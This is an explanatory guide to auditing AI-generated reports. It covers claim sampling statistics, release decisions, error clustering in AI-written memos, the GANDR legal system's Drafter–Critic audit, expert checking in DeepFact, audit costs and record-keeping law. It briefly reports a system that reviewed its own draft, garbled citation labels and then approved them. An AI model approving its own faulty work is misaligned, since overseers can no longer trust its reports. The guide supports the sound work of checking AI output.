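Suppose the health ministry from the insulin example commissions a full report on its supply. The report contains 180 claims. It recommends keeping Halden as the main supplier and signing a second contract with a smaller company, Orrin (also invented).

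The reviewer first identifies the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. There are 30, including those about Halden's bank loan and Orrin's production capacity, and the reviewer checks them all. A random sample of 60 claims from the whole report would have a two-in-three chance of missing any given one of them.

Of the 30 key claims, 29 pass. The remaining claim is that Orrin can make 2 million vials a year, but the cited page gives that figure for Orrin's parent group. Orrin's own capacity is 600,000.

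The reviewer has a computer pick 60 of the other 150 claims at random. Three are unsupported: the year a factory opened, a market share that the cited page doesn't give, and a sentence about Halden's history with no source.

Three out of 60 is 5%, but another sample would probably give a different figure. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives a range from −0.5% to 10.5%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

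centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that failed, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 60, the centre is 7.7% and the half-width is 6.0 points, so the interval runs from about 1.7% to 13.7%.

This formula assumes a very large set of claims, but the reviewer has already read 60 of the 150. To correct for that, we replace n with n(N − 1)/(N − n), where N is the size of the set. That gives 60 × 149/90, or about 99, and narrows the interval to roughly 2.2% to 11.2%, so between 3 and 17 of the 150 claims are probably unsupported. The reviewer has found three of them. The best guess is that the 90 unread claims contain four or five more, though there could be as many as 14.

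The interval covers only the luck of the draw. If the reviewer wrongly passed some claims, the true rate is higher.

### How many clean claims are enough

Suppose instead that every sampled claim passes. If a share r of a large set is unsupported, the chance that n random claims contain no bad one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, that chance has to be 5% or less:

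(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Rate to rule out | Random claims needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

For 2%, 0.98¹⁴⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under it. A single failure raises the requirement from 149 claims to 236.

A smaller sample is enough when the set of claims is small. To show that fewer than 2% of the ministry's 150 claims are bad, the reviewer has to rule out three or more bad claims, which takes a sample of 95 with none. It may then be simpler to read the other 55 as well.

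These figures apply only to random samples, not to claims that the reviewer picked because they looked doubtful.

### Release, repair or reject

The ministry should decide before the audit what would count as a failure, so that nobody adjusts the standard to fit the result. That standard should take into account which claims fail as well as how many.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All key claims pass, and the other errors are minor | Correct the errors and release |
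| A key claim fails, but the conclusion survives the correction | Repair, then check again |
| The conclusion falls, or the report contains invented sources | Reject |

The ministry's report needs correcting. Orrin can supply less than a third of what the report assumed, so the second contract has to be smaller, and the ministry may need a third supplier. If Orrin had made no insulin at all, the recommendation would have been wrong and the ministry should have rejected the report. Invented sources would also justify rejecting the report, even if they supported only minor claims, because they cast doubt on how the whole report was produced.

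Before releasing the corrected report, the reviewer should look for other errors with the same cause. The model confused Orrin with its parent group once, so every claim about Orrin needs checking, including those outside the sample.

Luo and colleagues found strong evidence that errors can cluster like this. They had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from company filings, and software then compared 77,272 claims with the same filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. (When people reviewed 200 of the contradictions, they confirmed 188.)

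OpenAI's Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of memos with errors. If its errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, because memos with errors contained three on average. About a third of Codex's errors were false statements that a company hadn't disclosed a figure. A reviewer who finds one of these should search the rest of the memo for the phrase "not disclosed".

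### Tests of the system itself

An audit covers one report. An organisation that plans to use the same system for hundreds should also give it questions to which the testers know the answers. These tests target errors described in earlier sections:

| Test | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the collection can't answer | Ask for a price that no document gives | Say that the documents don't give it |
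| Superseded documents | Include last year's tax guide and this year's regulation | Use the new threshold |
| Similar entities | Ask about Orrin when the documents cover only its parent group | Not present the group's figures as Orrin's |

A system that declines every question would pass the first and third tests. Testers should therefore pair each unanswerable question with a nearly identical one whose answer is in the documents. For the second test, they can also remove the new regulation and ask again. The system should then give the date of the old guide, so the reader knows how old the figure is.

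The sample sizes above apply here too. If the system passes 59 different questions of one kind without a failure, that is enough to show a failure rate below 5% on questions like those. Asking the same question 59 times doesn't show this, but testers should still repeat each question a few times because answers can change between runs. They should rerun the whole set whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the search.

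### A legal system with a built-in audit

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal question-answering system that attaches a claim-by-claim audit to every answer. A language model called the Drafter receives a question and eight retrieved passages, then writes an answer in five labelled blocks: the conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Every claim in the explanation and application must end with the label of a passage.

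The Critic, which is the same model in a fresh session, then checks the draft. It receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It marks each claim in the explanation and the application as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

A simple program controls whether the answer is released. It checks only that the five blocks are in order and that both conclusions contain text, so the Critic's verdicts have no effect on release. If a draft fails this format check, the Drafter tries again, for up to three rounds in all. If none passes, GANDR returns the last draft marked as failed, which happened in 13 of 925 runs. In one printed example, the answer included the claim that a contract did not cover who owns intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported, and GANDR released the answer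 with that flag attached.

The researchers also tried giving the Critic control by requiring at least 95% of the claims to pass. Repeated rewriting lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 48.1%, and 92.7% of runs ended marked as failed.

An answer counts as accurate here if an LLM judge accepted its conclusion and every citation pointed to a retrieved passage, whether or not the passages supported the claims. The best-scoring alternative, the same model with a similar prompt and no Critic, scored 59.5% on the same 185 questions. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, GANDR's lead shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2. Qian and colleagues don't attribute any of the lead to the audit, and they note that part of it may come from differences in the prompts.

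GANDR gave the same correct conclusion with valid citations in all five repeated runs on only 46% of questions. It got all 20 employment law questions right, but with a sample that small, the Wilson interval for its accuracy extends down to 84%.

To test the Critic, two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the 131 claims where they agreed, 80% of the Critic's flags were justified, and it caught 88% of the claims with inadequate support. Its choice among the four labels matched theirs less than half the time, so a flag is only a reason to check the claim.

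The Critic caught 88% of the inadequately supported claims in the test, but that figure probably overstates how well it would do in everyday use. The researchers drew equal numbers of claims from each of the Critic's four labels, so only about a quarter of the sample had passed. The published rates imply that the Critic flagged 96 of the 131 claims, 77 of them rightly, and passed 35, of which 11 lacked adequate support. If it passed 80% of claims in everyday use, and the same shares of its flags and passes were wrong, then out of 1,000 claims it would correctly flag about 160 and wrongly pass about 250. It would catch only 39% of the inadequately supported claims, and a reviewer who read only the flagged ones would miss the rest.

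Searching was also easy in this test, because the collection included the text each question was about. The test shows how well GANDR cites material it has been given, but doesn't cover open-ended legal research.

### Who should do the audit

A separate session keeps the Critic from reading the Drafter's justification and agreeing with it. Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with a system that reviewed its own draft in the same session. That system often garbled passage labels and then approved them, and it scored only 21.6%. But a fresh session doesn't remove the model's own biases, which a different model might not have. The people who labelled GANDR's claims also worked on the project, and the researchers concede that their expectations may have influenced the labels.

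Likewise, a consultant whose payment depends on a report shouldn't choose which of its claims to check. The client can draw the random sample or ask somebody who didn't work on the report to do it.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good audit. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hired specialists with PhD-level training to check AI research reports in their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be true or false. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

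Specialists' scores rose to 80.4% after they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and evidence, and to 90.9% after three rounds with successively better checkers. In the first round, they corrected 32 wrong verdicts but changed 4 right ones to wrong. On another 16 claims, the specialist and the checker were both wrong, and nobody noticed. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

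The ministry could copy two features of this experiment. The reviewer should record a verdict on each claim before seeing the software's, then recheck the claims where the two differ. Somebody else can plant a few errors in the list of claims to measure how many the reviewer catches, and remove them afterwards.

### What an audit costs

Huang and colleagues spent over 400 hours of expert time on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At that rate, the ministry's audit of 90 claims would take 38 hours. It should take less, because the audit only compares claims with the pages they cite, while Huang's specialists had to compare them with the scientific literature.

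Software is much cheaper. The researchers' own checker, which reads whole documents, cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 and was right 83.4% of the time. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. At these rates, checking 180 claims would cost about $209, or $38 in groups of ten. Four older checkers that rely on short search extracts scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, slightly worse than the roughly 59% that marking every claim as supported would have scored. GANDR's audit is cheaper still, raising the cost of an answer from about 2 cents to 6 with GPT-5.4.

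Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring audit effort as the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim. By their definition, a research agent is auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it. It is fairer to compare the checking time with the time a person would need to write the same report than with the agent's own running time. An agent can write a report in 20 minutes, and hardly any report could be checked in far less time than that. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) similarly asks whether automating reviews saves work or recreates the same hours in verification, exceptions and maintenance.

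### Records that the law requires

Existing rules rarely require everything an auditor needs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is half as long as US intelligence agencies must generally keep records of changeable sources. Six months might also be too short for a dispute like the one over Deloitte's report, which the Australian department was still correcting seven months after the report's date.

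A general research assistant may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Even among high-risk systems, the Act sets minimum log contents only for those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Other systems' logs could therefore comply without including the retrieved passages. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs also miss failures in how people work with AI, such as poor oversight.

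Using AI doesn't by itself create a US federal record, according to a National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) memo of 21 August 2026, reported in GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether an agency must keep a prompt or an output depends on how staff created and used it. Prompts that staff share with colleagues or use for official purposes are records, FedScoop reported, but agencies needn't keep query results that nobody used. An auditor looking for evidence omitted from a report might need those unused results. If AI material counts as a record, agencies may dispose of it only under an approved schedule, according to NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

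State rules can be stricter. In Washington State, any exchange with a generative AI tool that relates to public business is a public record, according to Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024).

Some professions have their own rules. In the UK, guidance from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors of company accounts, requires them to document AI tools in the audit file under ISA (UK) 230, the standard on audit documentation. The file needn't contain everything the firm knows about how a tool was built. In March 2026 the FRC added its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which covers the risks that a tool produces bad output, that staff misuse good output and that the method breaks auditing standards. The firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit's quality, whatever tools they use.
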